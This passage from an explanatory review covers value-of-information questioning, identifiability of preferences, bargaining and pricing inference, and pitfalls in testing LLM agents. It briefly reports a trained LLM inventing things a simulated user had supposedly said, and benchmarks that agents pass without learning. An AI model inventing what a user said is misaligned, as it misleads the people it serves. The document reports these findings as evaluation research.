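| Value of information | 11.5–11.8 | 8.0–8.1 | 14.14 | 9.07 |

The best fixed number of questions is twenty at a cost of 0.01 and ten at 0.05. Without any tuning, the value-of-information agent came close to the best score in one case and achieved it in the other. It did especially well on flights, where at the lower cost it averaged 1.5 questions and earned the same reward, 0.36, as an agent that always asked four.

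Dong and colleagues report that their agent matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The exceptions came when the penalty for asking a question was high. With Gemini-2.5-Flash on the animal and diagnosis tasks, the agent led by 1.36 points at a penalty of 0.05 but trailed by 0.90 at a penalty of 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, whereas never asking would have scored 0.

Errors in the agent's estimates may explain this. With 100 equally likely animals, the exact value of a first yes/no question is 0.01, so at a cost of 0.05 per question the agent should not have asked any. GPT-4.1 asked more than 11 questions per animal at that cost and identified 74% of the animals correctly. It must have valued its early questions much more highly than Bayes' rule implies, which is possible because the LLM's re-estimated probabilities need not follow the rule. Here the error helped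 by compensating for a method that evaluates only one question ahead. When the cost is high, the same error would make the agent ask too many questions.

Two games from the study show how the stakes affect when an agent should stop asking questions. Each question cost 0.05. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent was only 55% confident after eight questions that the animal was an alpaca, but it correctly stopped because another question was worth no more than its cost. An agent that waited for 90% confidence would have continued to question 17 and given the same answer. In the diagnosis game, confidence reached 90% after nine questions, but the diagnosis, irritable bowel syndrome, was wrong. Another question was still worth 0.70, so the value-of-information agent continued to question 13 and changed its diagnosis to constipation.

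### Asking when the answer would change nothing

An agent can sometimes tell that a question is worthless without estimating any probabilities. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested whether LLMs notice this. In their benchmark, the agent should act if some option is acceptable under every preference consistent with what it knows. It should ask if each possible preference allows an acceptable option but no single option suits them all. If no option meets the stated requirements, it should propose relaxing one, because no answer about preferences would help.

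In one example, four residents rank four apartments, and the rule is to choose the apartment that makes the least happy resident as happy as possible. Apartment 1 wins because nobody ranks it below third, while each of the others is somebody's last choice. If the agent knows that apartments 1 and 3 are the first resident's second and third choices but doesn't know their order, it should act without asking, because apartment 1 wins either way. If instead it doesn't know whether that resident ranks apartment 1 or apartment 2 last, it should ask, because the winner depends on the answer. Each answer would give the agent 1 bit of information if both orders are equally likely, but only the second question is worth asking.

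The researchers compared the models on 4,320 such tasks, covering apartments, meetings, the allocation of objects and the matching of pairs. Acting is right in half of them. GPT-6-Astra made the right decision 92.6% of the time, and 303 of its 321 errors came on tasks where it should have acted. Its error rate was 14% on those tasks and less than 1% on the rest. Claude-5-Sonnet had the same weakness, with error rates of 22% and 4%. Gemini-3.1-Pro intervened in 11% of the tasks where it should not have acted, and failed to intervene in 5.5% of the others.

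The wording of the prompt caused some of these errors. On 2,160 tasks from the same benchmark, Li and colleagues also tried prompts that stated what a valid response must contain, and GPT-6-Astra's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6%. It reached 97.6% when the prompt also asked for evidence, such as the best option under each possible preference. Listing those options is close to working out whether the answer to a question could change the decision.

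The wording had a much bigger effect on the share of responses that were fully correct, meaning that the action, question or repair also passed an automatic check. GPT-6-Astra's share rose from 50.8% to 94.4% with the clearer prompt. Under the original wording, the model recognised all 720 impossible requests among the 4,320 tasks but failed the check on every one because it omitted a required field or left it empty.

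The benchmark's rule ignores probabilities and costs. With the eight travellers, an agent following it would always ask a question, even one that cost more than the 0.875 it could be worth. Regret-based elicitation, a decision-theoretic approach that Craig Boutilier and colleagues developed in the 2000s, is more flexible. The *regret* of an option is how much worse it is for a given type than that type's best option. The agent chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, and asks questions to reduce that maximum.

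For the travellers, the standard booking has a largest regret of 10 and the safe one has a largest regret of 1, so the agent starts with the safe one. Asking "are you the eighth type?" reduces the largest regret to 0 whatever the answer, while the halving question may leave it at 1. The regret method selects the same question as value of information, but doesn't require an estimate of how common the eighth type is. Because it depends only on the worst case, however, it can keep an agent asking about a type that almost nobody belongs to.

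In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) propose training an LLM to ask good questions without calculating the value of each one. They start with a complete description of a user's taste in films and delete it piece by piece, from the most specific detail to the most general. They then train the LLM to ask for the missing pieces in the reverse order, so that it asks about genres before directors. However, this order reflects how general a question is, not how much the answer would improve a particular recommendation.

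### When no decision is fixed in advance

A question has value of information only if its answer could improve a decision. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, point out that recruiters, journalists and oral historians often ask questions without a specific decision in mind. Learning whether a candidate would relocate and learning whether they prefer coffee to tea can each provide 1 bit, but the first is much more useful to a recruiter. A fixed checklist could include relocation, but it would miss something unexpected, such as the candidate having once worked at NASA.

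An agent without a utility function may have to rely on an LLM's judgement of what is worth pursuing. De Lima and Yang found that this judgement depends heavily on the model. They gave 11 LLMs 142 short arguments on controversial topics and asked whether each was worth pursuing for each of 71 purposes. The score was the probability the model gave to "Yes". Most correlations between pairs of models were between 0.2 and 0.6. One argument was that a multi-party system makes majorities harder to reach. Three models scored it at 0.97 or higher for the purpose of opposing collectivism, while all three Qwen models scored it at about zero.

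The researchers then simulated interviews of 100 steps. At each step the interviewer had seven possible views to ask about, usually including four on the current topic, and chose the one its LLM scored highest. The simulated respondent confirmed each view with probability 0.5. The interviewer covered between 23 and 45 topics, depending on the LLM, compared with 33 when it chose at random. The experiment can't show which interviewer was better, because it didn't measure the value of what each one learned.

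It does show that models can fail to discount a question they have in effect already asked. Qwen2.5-14B scored views very similar to one the respondent had already confirmed. When told in the prompt that repeated information was less valuable, the model gave these views an average score of 0.82 without the history and 0.26 with it. With a neutral prompt, the average fell only from 0.90 to 0.89.

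## When can feedback never reveal the preference?

Three reliable answers are enough to find any of the eight travellers, but some preferences stay hidden however much feedback the agent collects. A preference is *identifiable* from a given kind of feedback if enough of that feedback would single it out. It is not identifiable if a type with a different preference would respond with the same probabilities to everything the agent could do. The likelihoods in Bayes' rule are then equal for the two types, so the odds between them never change. An agent that starts by giving one type twice the probability of the other will still do so after a million observations.

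### Differences that change no choice

Some of these hidden differences don't matter. If a traveller reliably takes the best flight, doubling all their utilities or adding 10 to each changes none of their choices. Feedback can't reveal the scale, but the agent doesn't need it to recommend a flight. Under the softmax model, doubling the utilities has the same effect as doubling β, so an agent that sees only choices can't tell a traveller with strong preferences who chooses carelessly from one with mild preferences who chooses carefully. The agent does need the scale when it books one flight for two people who disagree, because it has to judge which of them cares more.

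*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general rule for when ambiguity is harmless. A *reward* here is a utility that a person collects step by step. Let f(R) be the unlimited data that a person with reward R would produce, and g(R) the decision the agent should make for that person. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards that produce the same data also have the same correct decision, that is, if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). Whether the feedback is sufficient therefore depends on which decision the agent has to make.

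### Several rewards that fit the same behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* treats this ambiguity as a central difficulty, because many different rewards can make the observed behaviour optimal. One of them is a reward of zero for everything, under which all behaviour is equally good. The paper's solution is to pick the reward that best separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. This gives the agent a single answer, but that answer depends on this selection rule as well as on the observed behaviour.

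Suppose a traveller flies home through a hub airport. They might get 10 from arriving home and nothing from reaching the hub, or they might get 4 from reaching the hub and 6 from the last leg. Every complete journey is worth 10 either way, so no choice between routes can separate the two. The general form of this change is called *potential shaping*:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, s′ is the situation that follows and γ is the discount on future rewards (1 in this example). Φ assigns any number to each situation, such as 4 for the hub and 0 elsewhere. The traveller loses on leaving a situation whatever they gained from Φ on entering it. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that this is essentially the only ambiguity left if choices follow a softmax-like rule and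 the agent knows the discount and how actions lead to outcomes.

Potential shaping never changes which route is best, so it is harmless for choosing routes. It would matter if a storm closed the home airport and the agent had to decide whether to take a trip ending at the hub, because that trip is worth 0 under one reward and 4 under the other.

Skalse and colleagues describe another ambiguity, which depends on the odds a person faces. Suppose a connection is late half the time. A traveller who gets 10 from arriving on time and 0 from arriving late values it at 5 on average, and so does one who gets 5 either way. If the airline cuts delays to 10%, the connection is worth 9 to the first traveller and still 5 to the second. An agent that had watched them only under the old odds could not predict which of them would now pay more. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement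 learning*, confirm that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward, though watching the same person in several environments narrows the possibilities.

The agent also has to know what people believe, as with the nurse who ordered extra blood. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that behaviour can't reveal a person's rewards, beliefs and discounting all at once without further restrictions. A model with the wrong rewards can fit the behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what the person would do in new circumstances. Sometimes researchers can safely assume one of the unknowns. For example, a player serving in a match presumably wants to win the game, so researchers can fix that reward and infer beliefs from the player's serves.

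Pooling data from many users creates a similar problem. Suppose that in one population, half the travellers rank four flights W, X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the other half rank them X, W, Z, Y. In a second population, half rank them W, X, Z, Y and half X, W, Y, Z. Whichever of these flights are offered, the same share of people choose each one in both populations. But people who prefer W to X also prefer Y to Z in the first population, and Z to Y in the second. A recommender that sees only one choice per traveller can't distinguish the populations, so it can't use a new customer's choice of W to predict whether they prefer Y or Z. It could if it saw each traveller choose once between W and X and once between Y and Z.

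*On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) finds that choice frequencies reveal the mix of preferences behind them if everyone's preferences follow a model with aversion to risk and to disappointment, the two traits that defined Kim and colleagues' simulated investors. The result depends on this assumption about the form of the preferences and fails for some broader classes.

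A simpler limit is that people's choices reveal nothing about features that never vary between the options. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pairwise comparisons identify only differences in reward, and only over the options compared. Even hundreds of choices between nonstop flights give no direct evidence of how much a traveller minds a stop.

### Preferences and mistakes

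So far we have assumed that the agent knows how people turn preferences into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It models a person as a reward and a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including the person's biases. The agent sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

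Their first result is that any reward fits any behaviour if the planner can be anything. Suppose a traveller always books the cheapest flight. Here are four explanations:

- They want to save money and choose well.
- They want to spend as much as possible and always choose the worst flight for that purpose.
- They want nothing and book the cheapest flight out of habit.
- They get a reward for doing exactly what they do, whatever it is.

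More bookings won't help, because the explanations all predict the same bookings. The paper assumes that the agent already knows what the person would do in every situation, so there is nothing left to observe. It also applies an earlier theorem, which shows that whatever the agent does, its regret under some possible reward is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. The explanations from habit and from rewarded obedience need little more than a description of the behaviour, so they are close to the shortest possible. The explanation with everything reversed is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only adds a minus sign to the reward and another to the planner.

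They then argue that the sensible explanation is probably much longer. The amount people say they would pay for goods shifts with irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security number. A full account of someone's preferences would have to include how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument.

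This last step is a conjecture and the weakest part of the case. If the person's real goals and biases produce the behaviour, a program describing them might be the shortest way to generate it, even if that program is complicated, and the explanation from habit would be slightly longer. The same style of argument would also count against physics, since one can always replace the laws of nature with a single law that lists everything that happens. But these objections don't address the reversed explanation, which differs in length from the sensible one by only a few symbols, however long the sensible one is.

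Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people constantly judge each other's motives and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share such assumptions. For a booking assistant, assuming that people usually prefer what they choose is enough to rule out a traveller who wants to waste money. But it doesn't settle harder cases, such as a traveller who always books two days before leaving, at a high price. They may value keeping their plans open and be annoyed if the assistant booked early, or they may just keep putting it off and be grateful for the help.

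Researchers have tried to learn people's biases along with their preferences, as in the 2019 paper *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in an early attempt that starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. The starting point acts as a normative assumption because it is much closer to the sensible explanation than to the reversed one.

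A person's mistakes can even help an agent infer their preferences, if the agent understands those mistakes. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole, with a reward in each of two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their move reveals nothing about their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they like better. The agent therefore learns more from the optimist, provided it knows the person is one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats a wrong model of behaviour as a separate obstacle from ambiguity. A wrong model can make the agent confident in a mistaken conclusion, instead of leaving it uncertain as ambiguity does.

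### A high limit or a slow bargainer?

The same confusion between what someone wants and how they act arises in bargaining. Suppose a seller opens at $100 and then asks $90. The buyer knows that this seller gives up a fixed share of the distance to its limit with each offer:

next price = price − share × (price − limit)

A seller asking $100 might lower its price by a share of the gap between that price and its limit. With a limit of $50 and a share of 0.2, it would drop by 0.2 × $50 = $10. With a limit of $0 and a share of 0.1, it would also drop by 0.1 × $100 = $10. The buyer can't tell from one concession whether the seller is conceding quickly towards a high limit or slowly towards a low one, because that gives one equation with two unknowns.

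| Offer | Limit $50, share 0.2 | Limit $0, share 0.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 3 | 82 | 81 | 1 |
| 4 | 75.6 | 72.9 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 70.5 | 65.6 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 66.4 | 59.0 | 7.3 |

If the seller follows the rule exactly, the third offer reveals the seller's limit. But suppose each offer varies randomly around the price in the table, with a standard deviation of $2. Starting from even odds, a third offer of exactly $82 raises the probability of the $50 limit only to 53%. The average log₂ likelihood ratio in favor of the true seller is 0.18 bits. The information gain, which is the average drop in the buyer's entropy from its initial 1 bit, is only about 0.04 bits.

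By the sixth offer, the two predictions are more than three standard deviations apart, so a buyer can identify the limit if the bargaining lasts long enough. But a buyer who has to decide after three offers can't tell whether $40 would be acceptable.

If the seller can concede a different share of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer, its offers never identify the limit, because any limit below the lowest offer fits. A seller with a limit of $0 could offer $100, $90 and $82 by conceding 10% of the distance and then 8.9%. Such strategies are common in automated negotiation, where an agent may hold firm early and concede more near the deadline. In *A Data-Driven Method for Recognizing Automated Negotiation Strategies*, Li, Murukannaiah and Jonker (2021) make the problem manageable by assuming that the opponent uses one of ten known strategies. They train a neural network to recognise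 which one from the sequence of bids, even when the agent knows nothing about the opponent's preferences. The buyer can also learn from what the seller accepts. If the seller accepts $40, its limit is no higher than $40, however it chose its earlier offers.

### A price at which both types look the same

An agent's own choices can also make a preference impossible to identify. Suppose a seller meets a long line of buyers who are either all type A or all type B. At price p, a type A buyer buys with probability 1.5 − 0.01p and a type B buyer with probability 0.75 − 0.0025p. The seller can charge any price from 50 to 150 and believes there is a 1/3 probability that the buyers are type A.

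| Price | A buys | B buys | Revenue per buyer if A | Revenue per buyer if B | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 62.5% | 50 | 31.25 | 37.5 |
| 75 | 75% | 56.25% | 56.25 | 42.19 | 46.88 |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 125 | 25% | 43.75% | 31.25 | 54.69 | 46.88 |
| 150 | 0% | 37.5% | 0 | 56.25 | 37.5 |

The seller expects to earn most at 100, so it charges 100. Half the buyers accept that price under either type, so Bayes' rule leaves the belief at 1/3 and the seller keeps charging 100. It can't learn the type at that price, however many buyers it sees. It earns 50 per buyer on average forever, although it could have earned 56.25 by charging 75 to type A or 150 to type B.

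Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2012), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, analyse sellers who always charge the price that looks best for the next sale. They call a price like 100 *uninformative* and a belief like 1/3 *confounding*. A seller can get stuck at the confounding belief without starting there. They prove that when both demand curves are straight lines, the belief can approach the confounding value but never jump past it. By their formula, a seller in this example who starts at even odds always drifts towards the confounding belief if the buyers are type B, and does so half the time if they are type A. With some curved demand functions, the best price jumps over the uninformative one, and the seller learns the truth quickly.

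A little experimenting solves the problem. If the seller charges 150 until someone buys, a single sale proves that the buyers are type B, while ten refusals in a row would raise the probability of type A to 98%. Testing ten buyers at 150 instead of charging them 100 would cost about 125 in expected revenue. Knowing the type would be worth 6.25 on every later sale, so the test would pay for itself after about 20 more buyers.

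Harrison and colleagues simulated a similar remedy, in which the seller tries a test price whenever its belief comes close to the confounding one. With the best settings, the seller's total loss over 2,000 customers was about equal to the ideal profit from 4 customers. When the test price was itself the uninformative price, the loss was as high as the ideal profit from 144 customers.

Even a seller following the best long-run policy may never discover the true demand, as Rothschild (1974) showed in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*. Experiments cost money now and bring benefits later, so at some point another one may not be worth its cost. Koenker (2019), in *The Ignorant Monopolist Redux*, finds that prices meant to maximise discounted profit settle so quickly that the seller learns about demand only near the price it ends up charging.

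Game theory has a related idea for players who are confident and wrong. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines this equilibrium as one in which each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens but may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. Suppose a buyer is certain that a supplier would walk away from any offer below $100. The buyer offers $100 every month and the supplier accepts, so nothing contradicts the belief, even if the supplier would have taken $90. Unlike the seller charging 100, who knows that it is unsure, this buyer sees no reason to experiment.

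### Opponents who hide their type

The buyers in the pricing example respond honestly to each price, but a buyer who expects to deal with the same seller again may have a reason not to. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006) studies a seller who makes a buyer one offer in each of two periods and uses the first response to set the second price.

Suppose the product is worth either $100 or $50 to the buyer in each period. Only the buyer knows how often it will be worth $100, and the seller considers every frequency from 0 to 100% equally likely. The product is worth $100 today, and the seller asks $60. If the buyer accepts, they gain $40, but the seller concludes that the buyer probably values the product highly and asks $100 next time, which leaves the buyer no gain. If the buyer refuses, the seller asks $50 next time. A buyer with a 90% chance of valuing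 the product at $100 again expects to gain 0.9 × $50 = $45 from refusing, so they give up today's $40 and refuse. A buyer with a 50% chance expects to gain only $25 from refusing, so they accept.

The keenest long-term customers therefore respond like people who don't want the product. If the buyer is honest, an acceptance raises the seller's average estimate of the frequency from 50% to 67%, and a refusal lowers it to 33%. If the buyer is strategic, the estimate moves only to 53% or 48%. The response is still some evidence, but much weaker than a seller who trusted it would think.

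Loginova and Taylor find that the seller often does best by charging a price that reveals nothing, since trying to learn loses sales and brings in little information. The seller would do better if it could promise not to use what it learned, because without that promise a buyer who accepts honestly gets a worse deal next time.

Imitation can remove the evidence entirely, as it did when both kinds of supplier were equally likely to ask $117. Refusing a $60 price costs the buyer $40 today, which protects the seller because buyers with less to gain don't refuse. But a buyer loses nothing by saying "I can't go above $50", so anyone who wants a lower price can say it, whatever their limit is.

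### What a fair test can ask for

After the move from $100 to $90, a buyer who started at even odds between the two sellers should still be at even odds. Suppose one agent reports even odds and another says the limit is $50. If the limit is $50, scoring against the truth would reward the second agent for a guess, so a fair test scores both against the Bayesian reference instead. The test also shouldn't penalise an agent for failing to separate types that call for the same decision.

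Before running the test, the designer can compare the feedback that each pair of types would give to every action available to the agent. If two types always give the same feedback, the designer can score them as one or add a kind of feedback that separates them. If the opponent bluffs, the reference should use only what the agent has been told about the bluffing, because a reference based on the opponent's exact strategy would set a standard the agent couldn't meet.

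The seller who always charges 100 matches its Bayesian reference perfectly, as does an agent that makes only safe offers, so the test has to score its choice of prices separately. It is better to compare this seller with one who starts equally uncertain and experiments well than with one who knows the type. The gap between its 50 per buyer and the 56.25 available to a seller who knows the type would overstate how badly it chose, because no seller starting from the same belief could earn 56.25 on average from the first buyer.

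## Why is a good outcome weak evidence of learning?

Someone testing an agent also has to make an inference. They see that the traveller was happy or that the deal closed, and want to know whether the agent learned anything. By Bayes' rule, a success is evidence of learning only to the extent that an agent that had learned nothing would have been less likely to succeed.

Suppose one booking suits seven of eight equally common types of traveller. An agent that makes this booking for everyone and ignores all feedback succeeds 87.5% of the time. An agent that always identifies the type succeeds at most 100% of the time, so one success multiplies the odds in favour of this ideal learner by at most 1 ÷ 0.875, or about 1.14.

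The agent that ignores feedback has a 0.875¹⁰ ≈ 26% chance of pleasing all of ten different travellers. A tester who started at even odds between the two agents should then be 79% confident that this one is the ideal learner. It takes 23 successes in a row for the chance of a perfect record without learning to fall below 5%, a common threshold for ruling out luck. That threshold is too lenient if the tester is comparing many agents. Among 100 agents that all ignore feedback, about five would have a perfect record after 23 travellers.

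These figures apply only if the traveller is new each time. If the agent serves one traveller ten times, the booking either suits them every time or never does, so the chance of ten successes is still 87.5%. Successes after the first therefore give the tester no further evidence of learning.

If the booking suited only half the types, an agent that had learned nothing would have just a 3% chance of succeeding five times in a row. The tester therefore needs to know how often an agent could succeed without learning, which can happen in several ways.

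### Options that suit nearly everyone

Popular choices are often good guesses. *Diagnosing LLM-based Rerankers in Cold-Start Recommender Systems* (2026) compared an LLM-based film recommender with a popularity ranking for users with little or no history. The popularity ranking had a relevant film in its top ten 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% for the LLM-based system. Part of the gap arose because the LLM-based system's search step considered only a biased subset of the films. But popularity also helped, because the films people like tend to be fairly popular.

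The same thing happens with written answers. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 2,830 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer met a particular user's criteria and the other was written to avoid them. They tested whether reward models, which score answers, could pick the one the user would prefer. Without any information about the user, the best model was right up to 76% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between what individuals want and what most people want. Human raters also scored the answers that avoided the criteria about half a point lower, out of five, for relevance and helpfulness, and this difference in quality may have given the models another clue.

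An agent can sometimes succeed by doing nothing. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, checks whether the agent leaves the database in the right state, and in some tasks that means leaving it unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that quits immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks.

An agent that relies on a safe option does as well in the first round as in the last. It also fails the same people every time. The 87.5% in the traveller example is an average of 100% for seven types and 0% for the eighth.

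### Knowing what such people usually want

Suppose most people on Monday-morning flights care about duration, and an agent recommends the quick flight to all of them. Its recommendations look personal because they vary between travellers, but they depend on the day of the week, not on anything the traveller said. The agent has a good prior and never updates it, so it recommends the same flight to two Monday travellers who give opposite answers, and it does badly with anyone unusual for their group.

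*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a policy can score with only a good prior. An LLM wrote answers for simulated users who had hidden preferences about, for example, tone and level of detail. A score of 0 corresponded to an answer written without any knowledge of the preferences, and 100 to one written with full knowledge. A policy that asked nothing and assumed every user had average preferences scored between 72 and 82 on the four tasks. The paper's method, which asked five questions and updated its belief by Bayes' rule, scored between 77 and 87, a gain of only 4 to 6 points on each task.

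They also used reinforcement learning to train an LLM to ask questions. On maths problems it scored 76, slightly above the 74 of the policy that asked nothing, yet it asked every user the same questions whatever they answered. It may still have used the answers in its final prediction. On the two tasks where users had least in common, it scored 71 and 55, well below the other policy's 82 and 72.

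Giving an evaluator the wrong user's details can show how much of an apparent benefit comes from matching the response to the user. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator that knew nothing about the user preferred the untailored response to the tailored one in 62.5% of comparisons. That figure fell to 54.8% when the evaluator saw the user's profile. With a scrambled profile, 43% of that shift remained, so this part did not come from matching the user.

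### Several attempts at a small set

An agent allowed five different guesses among eight types will include the right one 62.5% of the time, even if it chooses its guesses before meeting the traveller. An agent that first asked three reliable questions, each halving the number of possible types, would need only one guess.

Guessing can also look like improvement. The first guess is right 12.5% of the time. If the agent reaches a fifth guess, only four candidates remain, so that guess is right 25% of the time, even though the agent has learned only which guesses were wrong. An agent that only eliminates wrong guesses has success rates of 1/8, 1/7, 1/6, 1/5 and 1/4 over its first five guesses. An agent that also learned from what the traveller said when refusing should beat those rates.

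*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of feedback from the effect of retrying on maths, programming, language and grid puzzles. LLMs had up to ten attempts at each problem, either with comments from a teacher model after each wrong answer or with no comments. Retrying without comments raised accuracy by 8 to 21 percentage points, depending on the type of puzzle. With the best available teacher for each model, accuracy rose by 18 to 37 points, so roughly half the improvement seen with good feedback also occurred without it. These puzzles have right answers and do not involve a user's tastes, but a shopping assistant that finds an acceptable product on its fourth try may also have succeeded through repeated attempts rather than by learning what the user likes.

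### Easy opponents

A traveller who accepts every offer makes any agent look good. The sign of this is a success rate that hardly changes with what the agent offers.

LLMs can be opponents of this kind. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which LLM agents bought things for customers from agents representing businesses. The buying agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer. A business's agent could therefore win many orders without learning anything about the customers. Simulated users can also be too obliging. When Bose and colleagues used a talkative one, their trained LLM invented things the user had supposedly said earlier, and the simulated user went along with this.

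An agent that depends on an easy opponent may fail when the encounter changes. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) tests a buyer whose offers rise in a straight line from 50% to 100% of its budget, whatever the seller does. An LLM only puts the offers into words. The score combines how good the price is with whether the buyer gets the product it wanted. When Gemini-3-Flash worded the offers for single products, the buyer scored 2.12, compared with 1.87 when the same LLM chose its own offers. When gpt-oss-120b worded them, against the same seller model, the buyer closed only 5% of deals and scored 0.10. The buyer got its high score without modeling the seller, but a tester who saw only the first pairing could easily have concluded that it had.

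### Giving in

An agent can also make its offers so generous that nobody refuses. The earlier seller's buyers have limits from $80 to $150 in steps of $10. Suppose the product costs the seller $60. Asking $80 closes every deal and earns $20 each time. Asking $110 closes only five deals in eight but earns an average of 5/8 × $50 = $31.25 per buyer. Neither price depends on feedback, so a seller can close every deal and still earn less than it would have at another price that required no learning.

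*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of three people with groups of three GPT-4o agents. The players in each group traded coloured chips whose value to each player was mostly private. In the medium-difficulty version, the groups of people achieved 59% of the possible gains and the GPT-4o groups achieved 62%. People tended to propose even swaps, which the others often refused. GPT-4o tended to offer many chips for few, and the other GPT-4o agents usually accepted these generous offers. Because GPT-4o never traded with people, the experiment can't show how it would have done against them.

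A closed deal also doesn't show whether the agent overlooked a better one. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an untrained selling agent pursued the buyer who opened at $10.50 because the other two had bid slightly less. That buyer had a budget of $25.40, while one of the buyers the agent ignored had a budget of $40.11.

Deal rates are therefore a weak measure of how well an agent bargained. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, agents that closed at least 97% of the feasible deals captured 52% to 69% of the available surplus. Slow bargaining can also waste value. The LLMs in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reached agreement at least 98% of the time, but only about two-thirds of the possible value remained after the study deducted the value lost to delay.

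### PrefBench: closing deals without learning about the buyer

*PrefBench* (Lei, 2026) tested whether LLMs could sell a fixed bundle of Mercedes sedan extras to buyers with hidden preferences. The seller sees the bundle's list price, its cost (half the list price), and the buyer's age band, income band, household, ownership history and main use for the car. It does not see how much the buyer would pay, which features they care about, how patient they are or how readily they walk away.

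The seller has up to five rounds. In each one it can name a price, accept the buyer's latest counter-offer or leave. The simulated buyer accepts any price up to their current limit. If the price is higher, they may walk away, refuse or make a counter-offer. The seller's profit is the price minus the cost, or zero without a deal.

Three LLMs and two simple policies each played the same 7,500 negotiations. The random policy usually names a price between about $3,800 and $60,000. The concession rule opens at 2.2 times the list price and is set to lower its price in equal steps to 1.1 times the list price by the last round.

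| Seller | Deals closed | Average profit | Profit per deal | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concession rule | 72.7% | $14,774 | $20,328 | 1.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.0% | $6,749 | $6,816 | 1.03 |
| Random policy | 57.7% | $6,572 | $11,392 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 99.9% | $5,980 | $5,988 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | $4,514 | $4,514 | 1.00 |

The LLMs closed the most deals, but two of them earned less than the random policy. The third earned slightly more, though its 95% confidence interval overlaps with the random policy's.

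The LLMs finished 99.5% of their negotiations with their first decision, before the buyer had reacted to anything, so their deal rate can't be evidence that they learned from the buyer's reactions. At most, they used the buyer's visible profile. They may have just priced close to the list price. If all the options are equally likely, an average bundle lists at about $13,700 and costs half that, so selling at list price would earn about $6,850 per deal, close to DeepSeek V4 Flash's $6,816.

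The concession rule's success isn't evidence of learning either. The rule adjusts its price when the buyer makes a counter-offer, but it never estimates the buyer's type. Lei fixed its opening price and floor in advance, without tuning them to the simulator. The rule earned more than twice as much as the best LLM, largely because it started high. Profit is a much better measure of a seller than the deal rate, but the most profitable seller here had no model of the buyer.

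Explaining the task more fully didn't help. A longer prompt that included a warning that a high deal rate was not enough raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's deal rate to 99.9% but lowered its average profit to $4,143. The models' reasoning modes were off in the main runs. In a trial of 100 negotiations with reasoning on, DeepSeek V4 Pro also finished every one in the first round and earned $5,232 on average.

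The results show that, in this benchmark, LLMs can follow the rules and close deals but still earn weak profits. Lei states that the results do not show LLMs to be generally poor at pricing. Lei defined the simulated buyers' hidden traits and reactions, so the profits are not estimates of real revenue. The study covers one product and mostly one prompt, and none of the LLMs was trained for the task.

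### Good inference, bad outcome

A bad outcome can be equally misleading. Suppose the seller with the $60 cost has one final offer left. From the evidence, it correctly concludes that the buyer's limit is $150 with probability 80% and $100 with probability 20%. Asking $150 earns 0.8 × $90 = $72 on average, while asking $100 always earns $40. The seller should ask $150, even though the buyer will walk away one time in five. In those cases, a seller that had learned nothing and always asked $100 would have made the sale.

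The ignorant seller earns more than the better one 20% of the time with a single buyer of this kind, but less than 1% of the time in total over ten such buyers. Comparing average profit over many negotiations therefore removes most of the effect of luck. Comparing deal rates is misleading over any number of negotiations, because the better seller closes fewer deals.

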